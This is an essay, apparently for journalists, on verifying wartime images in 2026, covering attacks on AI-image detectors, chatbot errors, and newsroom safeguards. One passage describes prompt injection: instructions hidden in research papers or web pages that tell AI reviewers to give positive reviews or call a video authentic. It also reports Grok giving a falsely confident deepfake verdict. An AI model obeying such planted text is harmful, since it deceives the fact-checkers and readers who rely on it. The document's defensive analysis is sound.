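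*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) proposes that a detector withhold its answer when it is uncertain. In that paper, a simple attack cut one detector's accuracy from 99.8% to 44.7%, and the published figures imply that it then caught only about 7% of the AI pictures. Withholding uncertain answers should help against some attacks, but Zhang and colleagues found that attackers with full knowledge of a detector tend to make it give wrong answers with unusually high confidence.

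Their own method, TRIM, checks whether the detector is abnormally sure or unsure, then whether its answer changes a lot when the picture is blurred, cropped and flipped. If a picture fails either check, TRIM reverses the detector's verdict. On altered pictures from two collections, TRIM was right 92% and 84% of the time on average, compared with 58% and 55% for the best rival defences.

Those results are good, but they have limits. When the researchers adapted their attacks to get past the first check, TRIM's average accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%, depending on the detector and the collection. They did not adapt an attack to both checks together, as a determined forger might. TRIM also doesn't solve the older problem of unfamiliar generators. With TRIM added, detectors trained on pictures from one generator were right only 55% to 66% of the time on unaltered pictures from other generators.

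Mavali and colleagues had some success with a different defence, which builds the detector on a network already trained to resist alterations. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence of this kind and found it about 76% accurate under one attack but at most 11% accurate under two others.

### Misleading clues, planted pages and hidden instructions

A forger can mislead a chatbot with text instead of calculated changes to pixels, because chatbots also process the words in a picture, in the post around it and on the web pages they find. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and their image-recognition system CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Newer models are much better at recognising objects, but text in a scene still strongly influences them. A forger could deliberately include misleading text like that on the "Venice Beach" shirt, which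 was there by accident and led Grok to the wrong country.

The text of a post can also influence the verdict on its video. When an X user asked Grok about Netanyahu's café video, it answered that it was "100% sure" the clip was a deepfake. According to NDTV, one of its reasons was that the original post described the clip as unreleased AI technology, which was the claim Grok had been asked to check.

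Propagandists can also publish false claims on large numbers of web pages for chatbots to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of about 150 sites, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. Chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda in the later test by NPR and NewsGuard, which suggests that they have improved, at least on stories that fact-checkers already know about.

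False information can reach a trusted site without anyone planting it. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the café video as a suspected deepfake in *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), citing a content creator "and other experts". AI wrote the summary, and a notice on the page says that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. A chatbot that found the page could easily cite the OECD and leave out the notice.

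Hiding instructions in the material being checked is a more direct method. A chatbot receives the user's question and the material as the same kind of text, so it may follow a sentence in the material as if the user had written it. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with concealed instructions for AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. A web page or a long witness statement could contain an instruction to call a video authentic. *InjecAgent* (Zhan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 followed planted instructions in 24% of tests. Those tests involved AI assistants with access to other software, not fact-checking, and GPT-4 is now very old, so the figure shows only that the problem exists.

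Developers can train models to ignore hidden instructions, but an editor has no good way to check that the training worked on a given page. This is another reason to use chatbots for leads and to confirm those leads directly, for example by comparing the street in a clip with a map, since a hidden instruction can change a chatbot's verdict.

### Invented heatmaps of Niloofar Square

On 1 March 2026 the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed people at the site of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. He was working for Iran's state-affiliated Student News Network. The wire service Parspix/ABACA distributed the pictures, and outlets including The Guardian and The Telegraph published them.

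Soon afterwards an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photos, together with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. The user concluded that the photos were "very likely all AI-generated images", and others shared the heatmaps as proof. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) gives the fullest account of the case.

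A forensic heatmap colours each part of a picture by how irregular it is, so the bright areas should match something in it, such as the outline of a pasted object. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed these heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani, found that they highlighted no meaningful feature. He added that detectors of AI-generated images typically assess a picture as a whole. İlke Demir, who runs a company that works on the origins of content, believed that AI had generated the heatmaps themselves. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

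Kouchari replied on Instagram with the original and edited versions side by side. Both showed the same three people, a young man, an elderly man and a girl in pyjamas, in identical positions. The originals had flat, natural light but the published versions were heavily processed, which may be why they looked artificial to some people. He didn't expect to convince his accusers, even by "uploading the raw photos and hundreds of other proofs". The post had 615 likes when he deleted it.

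Better evidence than his word came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. Vakili's pictures showed different victims. To fake both sets, someone would have had to generate two consistent views of one place and credit them to two working photographers. Vakili's pictures were not fully independent, because he was shooting for the same wire service. The Iranian state also wanted to publicise these casualties, which could explain why a state-affiliated outlet chose the pictures but is not evidence that AI made them.

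As anlen and Alimardani point out, the heatmaps didn't need to be convincing, because many people already distrusted anything connected with Iranian state media. The authorities had also cut internet connectivity to about 1% of normal, so few residents of the square could post their own pictures.

### Error level analysis on a screenshot

In the next case, the analysis was apparently real but meaningless. On 9 March, The New York Times published a photo by Arash Khamooshi of a crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square celebrating the choice of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. The same day, an X account named the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute (ERFI) called the photo "manufactured" and "fabricated". Its evidence included error level analysis, a method used to look for parts of a picture that someone has added or changed.

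Error level analysis relies on the fact that JPEG files save space partly by rounding numbers. Suppose, to simplify, that JPEG rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 10. A photo already saved this way contains only multiples of 10, so saving it again changes nothing. If someone pastes in part of another picture, that part may contain a 37, which the next save would round to 40. The method saves a test copy, subtracts it from the file and displays the differences, greatly brightened. The pasted part differs by 3 and shows up, while the rest stays dark.

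Real results are harder to read because sharp edges and busy textures also change more than plain areas do, so a genuine photo of a crowd waving flags will have many bright patches. The method also can't show that AI generated a whole picture, because every part of such a picture has been saved the same number of times.

ERFI made a more basic mistake. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, their newsletter on digital deception, explain that it ran at least some of its analysis on a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons and text around the photo. Silverman calls such a test "basically useless". Instagram compresses uploaded pictures, and a screenshot then redraws the photo at the size of the screen, with new pixel values. Together, these steps erase most of the record of earlier saves that the method relies on, so no result from this test could be evidence that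 the photo was edited or that it was genuine.

The account also posted a "normal map" of the screenshot. Video game and film artists use normal maps to make light fall realistically on surfaces, but applying one to a flat photo just turns changes in brightness into colours. Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay".

The first post in ERFI's thread drew over 600,000 views. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* describes how conservative commentators such as Mark Levin repeated the accusation. Some accounts also claimed that the photo was from 2020. The Times replied that Khamooshi had taken it on 9 March and that the analysis used a reposted version. ERFI later deleted the posts that called the photo fabricated, but by then its screenshots had spread through Iranian communities abroad, where many people had already accepted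 the claim.

### The café video and the 96.9% score

The score that people cited against Netanyahu's café video really came from Hive's detector. By mid-March, the rumour that he was dead had spread widely. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) cites a count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. Some people thought they saw a sixth finger on his hand in a press conference, and Grok's output supported the claim. On 15 March he posted a video from the Sataf café near Jerusalem in which he ordered coffee, joked about the rumour and held up both hands.

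IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* reproduces a post from that day in which an account called Sprinter Press said an app had shown the video to be "96.9% created with AI". Hive's figure was the probability that the video was AI-generated, but the post made it sound like the share of the video that was artificial.

The café then posted its own pictures of the visit. PolitiFact compared the video with footage of the interior from September 2025 and found matching beams and shelves. GetReal Security, a company that detects deepfakes, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. Subrahmanian and Postiglione, whose study of home videos had found detectors hardly better than guessing, got mixed results, but they established that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as some people had claimed.

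BOOM sent the video to WITNESS's rapid-response group, which passed it to three independent teams. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that none of the three teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation, and that all judged the video very likely authentic. They thought a phone's portrait mode probably explained the blurred background and smooth skin, and it may also have affected Hive's score.

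None of this ended the dispute. When Netanyahu posted another video the next day, people noticed a ring that seemed to disappear from his finger, and a Community Note on X called the footage fake. Tal Hagin, the Israeli analyst, told Chowdhury that when people learned that one piece of their evidence was wrong, they moved straight on to the next.

A screenshot of a detector's result also doesn't show how many detectors the person tried. Suppose that five tools each flag 13.3% of genuine files, the overall rate in NewsGuard's audit. Suppose also that each catches 80% of fakes and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one tool flags a given file is then about 51% if the file is genuine and almost 100% if it is fake. Someone who tries all five and posts only the worst result, without tampering with any of them, has evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with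 6 for a single test chosen in advance.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. Such dismissals become more believable as the public learns that convincing fakes exist. *«Είναι AI»* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site Techblog, gives examples from Tesla to Netanyahu. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's self-driving technology might be deepfakes, but the judge rejected the argument.

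In Iran, people were dismissing real images as fake before the 2026 war. When explosions hit Tehran in June 2025, fact-checkers at Factnameh expected old pictures with new captions but instead found people calling residents' genuine pictures fake, according to EDMO's *The First AI War*. The same actors can also both spread fakes and dismiss real footage. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) describes propaganda that used AI to invent fires on a US aircraft carrier while dismissing inconvenient real broadcasts as AI fakes. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) makes a similar point about Israel, whose prime minister had to prove that his own video was real. Citizen Lab's researchers had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

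An accusation that images are fake is hardest to check when it doesn't identify them. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't say which images he meant. He may well have been right about some of them, but nobody could test the claim, and it could cast doubt on any real video of the riots.

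*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports the best measurements, from five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw hypothetical responses from the politicians, including false claims that the story was fake. These claims raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video.

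This is encouraging for a newsroom that has footage, but the experiments predate today's video generators, and people may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake. The participants also saw only a politician's denial, without a heatmap or a 96.9% score to support it. Such evidence could well make a denial more effective, but nobody measured what viewers in the Iran cases would have believed without it, so those cases can't be used to estimate how much.

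General warnings about deepfakes may make it easier to dismiss real footage as fake. In two experiments, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warnings didn't help people recognise manipulated videos but made them more likely to think any video was fake, including real ones. Gregory, of WITNESS, recommends that journalists teach audiences how compression damages pictures and how detectors fail. That seems more promising than general warnings because it gives people reasons not to reject a real picture. He also told Chowdhury that human rights groups now verify genuine footage in advance because they expect someone to call it AI-generated.

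### Publishing detection methods or keeping them closed

Eddoubi and colleagues' results give developers some reason to keep their detectors secret, since alterations worked best when the attacker had the detector itself. But secrecy gave only limited protection, because alterations based on other detectors also worked on ones the researchers had set aside and made Sightengine miss every fake in the small commercial test.

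Hiding the code also doesn't help much if anyone can use the tool without limit. One attack that Zhang and colleagues tested needs only a detector's scores, and it reduced the accuracy of all the undefended detectors to about 1% or less. A company can make such attacks harder by limiting the number of checks or by returning a plain verdict instead of a score. But editors need the score to judge how strong the evidence is.

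Closed tools are also harder for outsiders to correct. Google updated its SynthID Detector after Full Fact had tested the public version. Publishing attacks on detectors can also help the people who defend them. Eddoubi and colleagues acknowledge that forgers could misuse their work, but argue that it introduces no new attack and lets developers test their tools. That argument is reasonable for attacks that are already public, but it would be weaker for a new attack on a tool that newsrooms rely on.

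On balance, companies should publish what their detectors look for, how much editing triggers a flag, and their error rates on different kinds of material. They could keep the trained network private, limit repeated checks by unknown users, and give independent testers fuller access. A forger would learn something from the published details, but probably less than from a few hundred unrestricted attempts to fool the detector.

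A tool's openness matters most when its result is disputed. Error level analysis is public, so anyone can misuse it, but this also let Silverman see from ERFI's own pictures what ERFI had done wrong. Hive's network is closed, so outsiders could show that the café video was genuine but could only guess why Hive gave it a score of 96.9%.

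## The oversight a newsroom needs before it delegates checks

A wrong score does harm only when somebody acts on it. Most of the people who acted on Hive's wrong score of 96.9% were strangers trying to prove a rumour, but an editor on deadline can make the same mistake in good faith.

### How people use a machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it from aviation and medical diagnosis, and says its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that summarises the research, distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. An editor makes an error of commission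 if she drops a resident's real video because a detector flagged it, and an error of omission if she runs old footage of the Tianjin explosion as new because the detector found no sign of AI.

In the best-known experiment with deepfakes, Groh and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge videos, then showed them a leading detector's score and let them revise their answers. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that people alone were right 66% of the time, the detector alone 65%, and people who had seen its score 73%. But Groh and colleagues found that when the detector was wrong, its score often made people less accurate.

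An improved average can hide this damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor judges 70 of 100 clips correctly by herself, and her detector judges 80 correctly. When she can see the detector's score, she gets 72 of those 80 right, up from 56, but only 6 of the other 20, down from 14. Her total rises from 70 to 78, even though she now gets fewer than half as many right among the clips that the detector gets wrong. A forger who tests a fake against popular detectors before posting it will send her those clips.

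In *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Sohrawardi and colleagues put 24 American journalists through role-played breaking news stories with a deepfake detector that could be wrong. They were diligent about verifying information but sometimes relied too heavily on the detector. The study was small and the decisions were simulated, but a real deadline is unlikely to make people more careful.

Telling staff to distrust the tools is not a good remedy, because people also ignore machines that are right. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this in lie detection, and frequent false alarms are known to make people stop using a tool.

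A better-supported remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Groh and colleagues' participants also answered first, and wrong scores still misled some of them, so it can't be a complete remedy. But it gives the newsroom a human judgement that the tool didn't influence, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

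A tool's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This difference is useful for choosing tools. A journalist took about half an hour to find the Minab school on a satellite map, while checking a marked kerb and a row of trees takes a minute or two. An editor has no comparable way to check a heatmap of a crowd, so the heatmap may only make a wrong verdict more convincing.

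In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people did better when they judged deepfakes again after learning the right answers, but many errors persisted and some people changed correct answers to wrong ones. The study didn't test people working with a detector.

People also do worse when they have no reason to be suspicious. The participants in *Diverse Misinformation* hadn't been told to look for deepfakes, and they were right only 51% of the time. Groh and colleagues' participants, who were right 66% of the time, watched different videos, so the gap is only a rough guide. But a picture editor choosing from a trusted agency's feed is in much the same position as the people who hadn't been told to look for deepfakes.

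### The Maduro picture

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. One of the pictures that followed showed him handcuffed, wearing a bloody shirt and held by a soldier. It reached German newsrooms through the photo agency ddp with the credit line "ddp/WD/Polaris", and the newspaper Berliner Morgenpost published it.

The picture of Maduro was AI-generated. According to Particle.news' *Photo Agencies Retract AI-Generated Image of Maduro After Forensic Review*, analysts at AFP ran it through the Verification Plugin, which gave an 84% likelihood of AI generation. Google's Backstory, which investigates where pictures come from, also found strong evidence of manipulation. The analysts had visual evidence as well. The soldier's little finger was missing, Maduro's undershirt was largely clean beneath the bloody shirt, and a scar on his forehead was more prominent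 than in verified pictures.

ddp confirmed that the picture had come from its partner agency Polaris without an AI label. ddp and another agency, laif, withdrew it and pointed to their rules against AI-generated content in journalism. By 9 January, Polaris had not explained where it got the picture. Berliner Morgenpost's publisher, the Funke group, removed it after hearing from AFP, published a correction and apologised to readers, as Ground News' *Viral Image of Nicolás Maduro Being Led Away From Plane Isn’t Real* (2026) summarises.

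The Australian news agency AAP later examined what appears to be the same picture. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* also points to the blood and the missing finger, but adds that no credible outlet had published the image, when one had. AAP's conclusion was right, but this piece of evidence was wrong. If its fact-checkers had found the newspaper's page before Funke removed it, the same reasoning would have counted as evidence that the picture was real.

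Fakes on social media met much more suspicion that day. An X user in Spain who goes by Ian Weber made another picture of the captured president with Gemini, cut off the visible watermark and posted it about 20 minutes after Donald Trump announced the capture. Hours before the White House released a real photo, members of the EBU's verification network used SynthID to expose a fake of Maduro being led to a plane, according to EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*. Fact-checkers expect fakes on X, but a picture with an agency credit looks as if somebody has already checked it. The difference probably stemmed from this and had little to do with how hard the fakes were to detect.

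### When several agencies share one source

The same weakness affected many more pictures in March. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) describes how the Dutch agency ANP removed roughly 1,000 photos of Iran because it suspected that AI had manipulated some of them. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws had used three of the photos. The German magazine Der Spiegel and Baig and Kietzmann's employer, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, had each used one. Deutsche Welle also found fakes among its pictures.

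Der Spiegel's picture was available from three agencies, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. All three got it from the French agency Abaca Press, which got it from an Iranian agency called SalamPix. An editor who saw the picture in three databases could easily have counted three confirmations, but all three copies came from one source. Kaptur's trade commentary *A question of trust* describes the chain, in which one agency vouches for the photographer, the next vouches for that agency, and the outlet vouches for the last one. If everybody relies on the check before theirs, more agencies don't make the picture any better verified.

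The genuine photos of Niloofar Square also carried Abaca's name, so a newsroom could not have separated real photos from fake ones by trusting or blocking that credit. Many agencies blocked SalamPix, which was reasonable, but they did so after publication.

German law gives newsrooms little reason to repeat an agency's checks, because the "agency privilege" generally lets them rely on material from recognised agencies. *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), from the German picture agencies' association BVPA, nonetheless leaves the final verification and the decision to publish with picture desks. It states that nobody can fully guarantee a picture's authenticity and that detection tools can only supplement human expertise. Agencies have an interest in shifting responsibility to their customers, but the SalamPix case supports the association's position. Newsrooms that rely on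 the privilege may be protected in court, but they can still publish false pictures.

A newsroom can't realistically check everything that agencies send. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day since the start of 2026, and a detector that flagged only 1% of genuine pictures would produce about 1,400 false positives a day. If DW checked only the pictures it was about to publish, a hypothetical 200, it would get about two false positives.

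### What newsrooms already require

The BBC has long told staff in its Editorial Guidelines not to assume that material from the public is accurate. The Associated Press's 2023 rules on generative AI require journalists to treat a chatbot's output as unvetted source material. Reuters told staff the same year that reporters and editors would remain responsible for approving any content that relied on AI. These rules establish who is responsible, but not how much weight to give a detector's flag.

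Published fact-checks give a better idea of how the work is done. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* explains under "Method" that the EBU's network used a watermark detector and then compared visual details with verified reports. To check one image, Full Fact used a watermark in a closely similar version, the opinions of two outside experts, real footage of Maduro's arrival, and a statement from the account that had apparently posted the image first. CBS News told its audience that the detection tools it had used on some pictures can be inconsistent or inaccurate, but can still help flag suspicious images.

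The order of the checks matters too. In *Wird OSINT-Journalismus jetzt überflüssig?!*, their training slides for journalists, Bayer and Scharfenberg (2026) start with a quick reverse image search and the metadata. Journalists then judge for themselves whether the scene is plausible and roughly where it is. They use SynthID, chatbots and detectors only after that, and call in outside experts if doubts remain. Journalists therefore form an opinion before they see results from these tools, as researchers on automation bias recommend.

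The design of the Verification Plugin fits this approach fairly well. Milner and colleagues chose not to reduce its results to a "fake" or "real" label, and they added pop-ups that explain what each classifier measures after users asked for clarification. But its tools vary a lot in performance. In tests, its best detector of machine-written text had a macro F1 of 0.85, while its classifier for persuasion techniques had 0.24. The second task is harder because it has 23 categories, but a newsroom should still approve the plugin's functions one at a time.

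The procedure doesn't help if nobody follows it. On 15 February, the German public broadcaster ZDF illustrated a report on US immigration raids with footage of an arrest in Florida in 2022 and an AI-generated clip. The clip still carried a visible Sora watermark, which anyone who looked closely could have read without a detector. The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that an earlier version, broadcast two days before, had been accurate.

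### Which checks software can do

| Task | What software may do | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier copies and known fakes | Search and report matches | A person opens the match, and finding nothing counts for little |
| Sorting incoming files | Decide what staff look at first | Staff also check a random sample of what it ranked low |
| Transcribing and translating | Produce a draft | Someone who knows the dialect listens to every sentence the newsroom quotes |
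| Estimating place and time | Suggest candidates | A colleague can repeat each step on a map or with a solar calculator |
| Reading signed records and watermarks | Report what it found | The editor knows what the result covers, and a missing record or mark clears nothing |
| Looking for traces of AI | Give a score | The newsroom has measured the tool's error rates on its own files |
| Deciding whether a file is real or fake | Nothing on its own | An editor decides, using other evidence too |
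| Judging whether a witness is honest | Nothing | Staff check the details of the account |

Searching for known fakes is the easiest task to delegate, because a person can confirm a match at a glance. In March, several Taiwanese outlets published an AI-generated picture of Maduro in a cell, which fact-checkers had debunked in January, according to Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* (2026). An automatic comparison with a database of debunked pictures could have caught the image before publication, if the database included it.

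When software sorts clips, a newsroom needs to check a random sample of those ranked low, because staff would otherwise miss the software's mistakes. Suppose it ranks 1,000 clips a day and staff look at the top 100. If they also look at 20 random clips from the other 900 each day, they will have checked 300 of the lower-ranked clips after 15 days. Finding three important clips among those 300 would suggest that the software leaves about nine important clips a day out of the top 100.

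### The reasons for each safeguard

Most of the rules a newsroom needs for the remaining tasks respond to something that has already gone wrong.

| Rule | Failure it responds to |
|---|---|
| Test each tool on the newsroom's own files | Detectors with good published results missed nearly all fake crisis videos |
| Repeat the test after every update | GPT-5 located photos less well than the model before it |
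| Save the exact file, the prompt and the full answer | The Intercept couldn't give Google the wording of its prompt |
| Start a new chat for each file | Gemini repeated its result for one file when asked about the next |
| Require two independent kinds of evidence | Three agencies offered a SalamPix fake from the same source |
| Name the editor who decides | ZDF broadcast a clip with a visible Sora watermark |
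| Contact the uploader before calling a file fake | An X user called Kouchari's photos AI-generated, but he had the originals |
| Say exactly what is uncertain | Google's label "made or edited" covered both inventions and retouching |
| Correct mistakes openly | Grok's false verdict on Minab spread further than the correction |

The newsroom's test set becomes more useful when a company updates its tool, because staff can rerun the same files and see which verdicts changed. Suppose the old version flagged 6 of 300 genuine clips, and the new one drops 2 of those flags and adds 11, for a total of 15. If the update had made the tool neither stricter nor more lenient, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would happen only about 2% of the time. The newsroom should then recalculate the likelihood ratio before using another flag from that tool. Companies don't always announce updates, so it also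 makes sense to repeat the test about once a month.

Applying the rule on independent evidence means checking whether one cause could produce both results, as compression can with two detectors. A single error would be much less likely to explain both a detector's flag and the discovery of an earlier copy of the picture.

The editor who decides must be able to refuse publication, and she should write down her reasons in a sentence or two. Automation bias appears to depend partly on accountability, so putting her name to the decision may make her more careful. It also makes it easier to find out afterwards what happened. heise online's *ZDF* reports that the broadcaster first blamed the missing AI label on a "technical error". A commentary, heise online's *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*, argued that stupidity was an unlikely cause, because the version broadcast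 two days earlier had used authentic images at the same point. A record of who approved the clips, and why, would have left less room for speculation.

Contacting the uploader can quickly settle whether a picture is genuine. The Daily Tribune's *‘Never expected this’: Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward* carries an AFP interview with Weber, who said he had made the picture of Maduro that drew millions of views. A witness with a genuine picture may have the unedited original. If contact would endanger the person, or if nobody replies, the newsroom can still call a picture fake on strong evidence, such as an identical picture from before the event, but it should not do so based only on an automated score and an unanswered message.

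Bayer and Scharfenberg ask what "verified" means. Readers can't tell from the word whether a newsroom spoke to the photographer or only ran a search, so it is more honest to publish the steps: "We matched the buildings to satellite images and spoke to the person who filmed this. We have not established what caused the explosion."

A vague disclaimer can't replace verification. SEE Check's *The Arrest of Nicolas Maduro Accompanied by an AI-Generated Photograph* describes outlets in Montenegro that published a fake picture with a note that it was unconfirmed. Such a note is reasonable if the newsroom is sure that a video is genuine but doesn't know, for example, who fired the missile it shows. If the newsroom doubts that a picture is real, it shouldn't use it as an illustration. Even a newsroom with plenty of staff and expertise can run out of time to check. According to McCarthy Tétrault's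 *Maduro photos show the challenge of determining whether evidence is AI generated*, the New York Times had three supposed photos of Maduro and couldn't verify any of them before going to print.

Corrections should identify the picture and explain what was wrong with it. RTL listed the SalamPix images it had taken down and gave its reasons, and DW put a correction under each article it changed. The newsroom should also add every file it misjudged to its test set, so that the set contains more of the material its tools handle poorly.

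### The port clip from arrival to publication

Here is how the rules would work for the clip of the silos. The numbers are invented.

The verifier sees the post at 19:46. She saves the clip, records its hash and writes down her first impression, which is that it is probably real phone footage but nothing yet supports the word "missile". The database of known fakes has no match. A reverse image search on stills from the clip finds the longer Telegram version from 19:29, and she messages its owner to ask if he is safe and request the original file.

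Next she runs the technical checks. She finds no signed record and no SynthID mark, but their absence is little evidence either way. The detector flags the clip. On the newsroom's test set, it flags 40% of fakes and 8% of genuine bystander videos, so a fake is five times as likely to be flagged as a genuine video. In the desk's log, 30% of similar clips, with no older copy and no watermark, turned out to be fake, which puts the odds of a fake at 3 to 7 before the flag. The flag multiplies those odds by five, to 15 to 7, or a probability of about 68%.

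The verifier keeps checking the clip because the detector's score of 68% is well inside the undecided range and conflicts with their own first impression. An editor who trusted the tool too much would drop the clip at this point.

The verifier opens a new chat, saves the prompt, and gets a chatbot's suggestion for the name on the blurred pharmacy sign. The verifier then finds the street on a map and marks the pharmacy, the silos and the river bend on both a still and a dated satellite image. A colleague repeats the match without help. The match places the camera at a block of flats, and the resident, who has now replied, lives on the right side of it. During a short video call, he shows the silos from inside his room.

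This establishes that he lives there, but the pharmacy and the silos would also match if a video generator had made the clip from a real photo of the view. Bayer and Scharfenberg warn that geolocation, chronolocation and a plausibility check are no longer enough, and that journalists need to do more work on their sources.

So the verifier looks for evidence of the explosion itself. A ferry company has a webcam across the river, and its operator sends her the recording directly. It shows a flash behind the same silos at 19:21 that evening. She estimates that such a recording is at least 50 times as likely if the clip is genuine as if it is fake. The odds of a fake fall to 15 to 350, or about 4%, which is below the 10% limit for running the clip. Her estimate is rough, but even a figure of 20 would put the chance of a fake just under 10%. The webcam recording also rules out every other night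 since the crane went up.

The cause of the explosion is still unconfirmed. The webcam shows no streak, but it saves only one picture every two seconds. The resident admits he had read about a missile on Telegram before he recorded his voice message, and nobody has found debris. The duty editor approves the clip at 21:10 with this caption: "An explosion at the port at about 19:21 on Tuesday, filmed from a nearby flat. Residents describe a missile strike. We have not confirmed the cause." The newsroom publishes a copy of the clip without metadata or the resident's name.

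If inspectors find two days later that grain dust exploded, the newsroom will have to update the story, but it won't have to retract anything. The clip goes into the test set as a genuine video that the detector flagged.

### Newsrooms that can't afford all this

That check took 84 minutes and involved four people, counting the webcam operator. A local paper with two people on shift can't do this for every clip, and a live news channel may not wait until 21:10 while its competitors are showing the footage. BVPA's paper argues more generally that publishers who expect better checks have to pay for them, at a time when agencies and publishers are both short of money.

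A detector too unreliable to give verdicts may still be useful for deciding which files people check first. How useful depends on its AUC on that material. Suppose a desk receives 100 clips a day, 20 of them fake, and has time to check 20. If it chose clips at random, it would find about four fakes. If it checked those with the highest scores from a detector with an AUC of 0.9, it would find about 13, assuming the scores follow bell curves. With an AUC of 0.55, it would find about five. The conventional detectors in Liang and colleagues' test scored about that low on crisis videos, so using one to sort a wartime queue would save hardly any work.

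Small newsrooms can sort clips more reliably by factors other than a detector's score, such as whether the clip matches a known fake, how many people have already seen it, and how much harm a mistake would do. If they do use a detector to sort clips, the software should hide the score until the person checking the clip has written down an opinion. Clips at the bottom of the queue are still unverified, and a low score doesn't make them fit to publish.

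Saving the file, running a reverse image search and writing to the uploader are among the most useful steps, and they take perhaps ten minutes and need no paid software. A small newsroom can wait for a network such as the EBU's to publish its findings, then check the network's steps instead of repeating the investigation. If it has no time even for that, it can leave the clip out and report that residents heard an explosion at the port.
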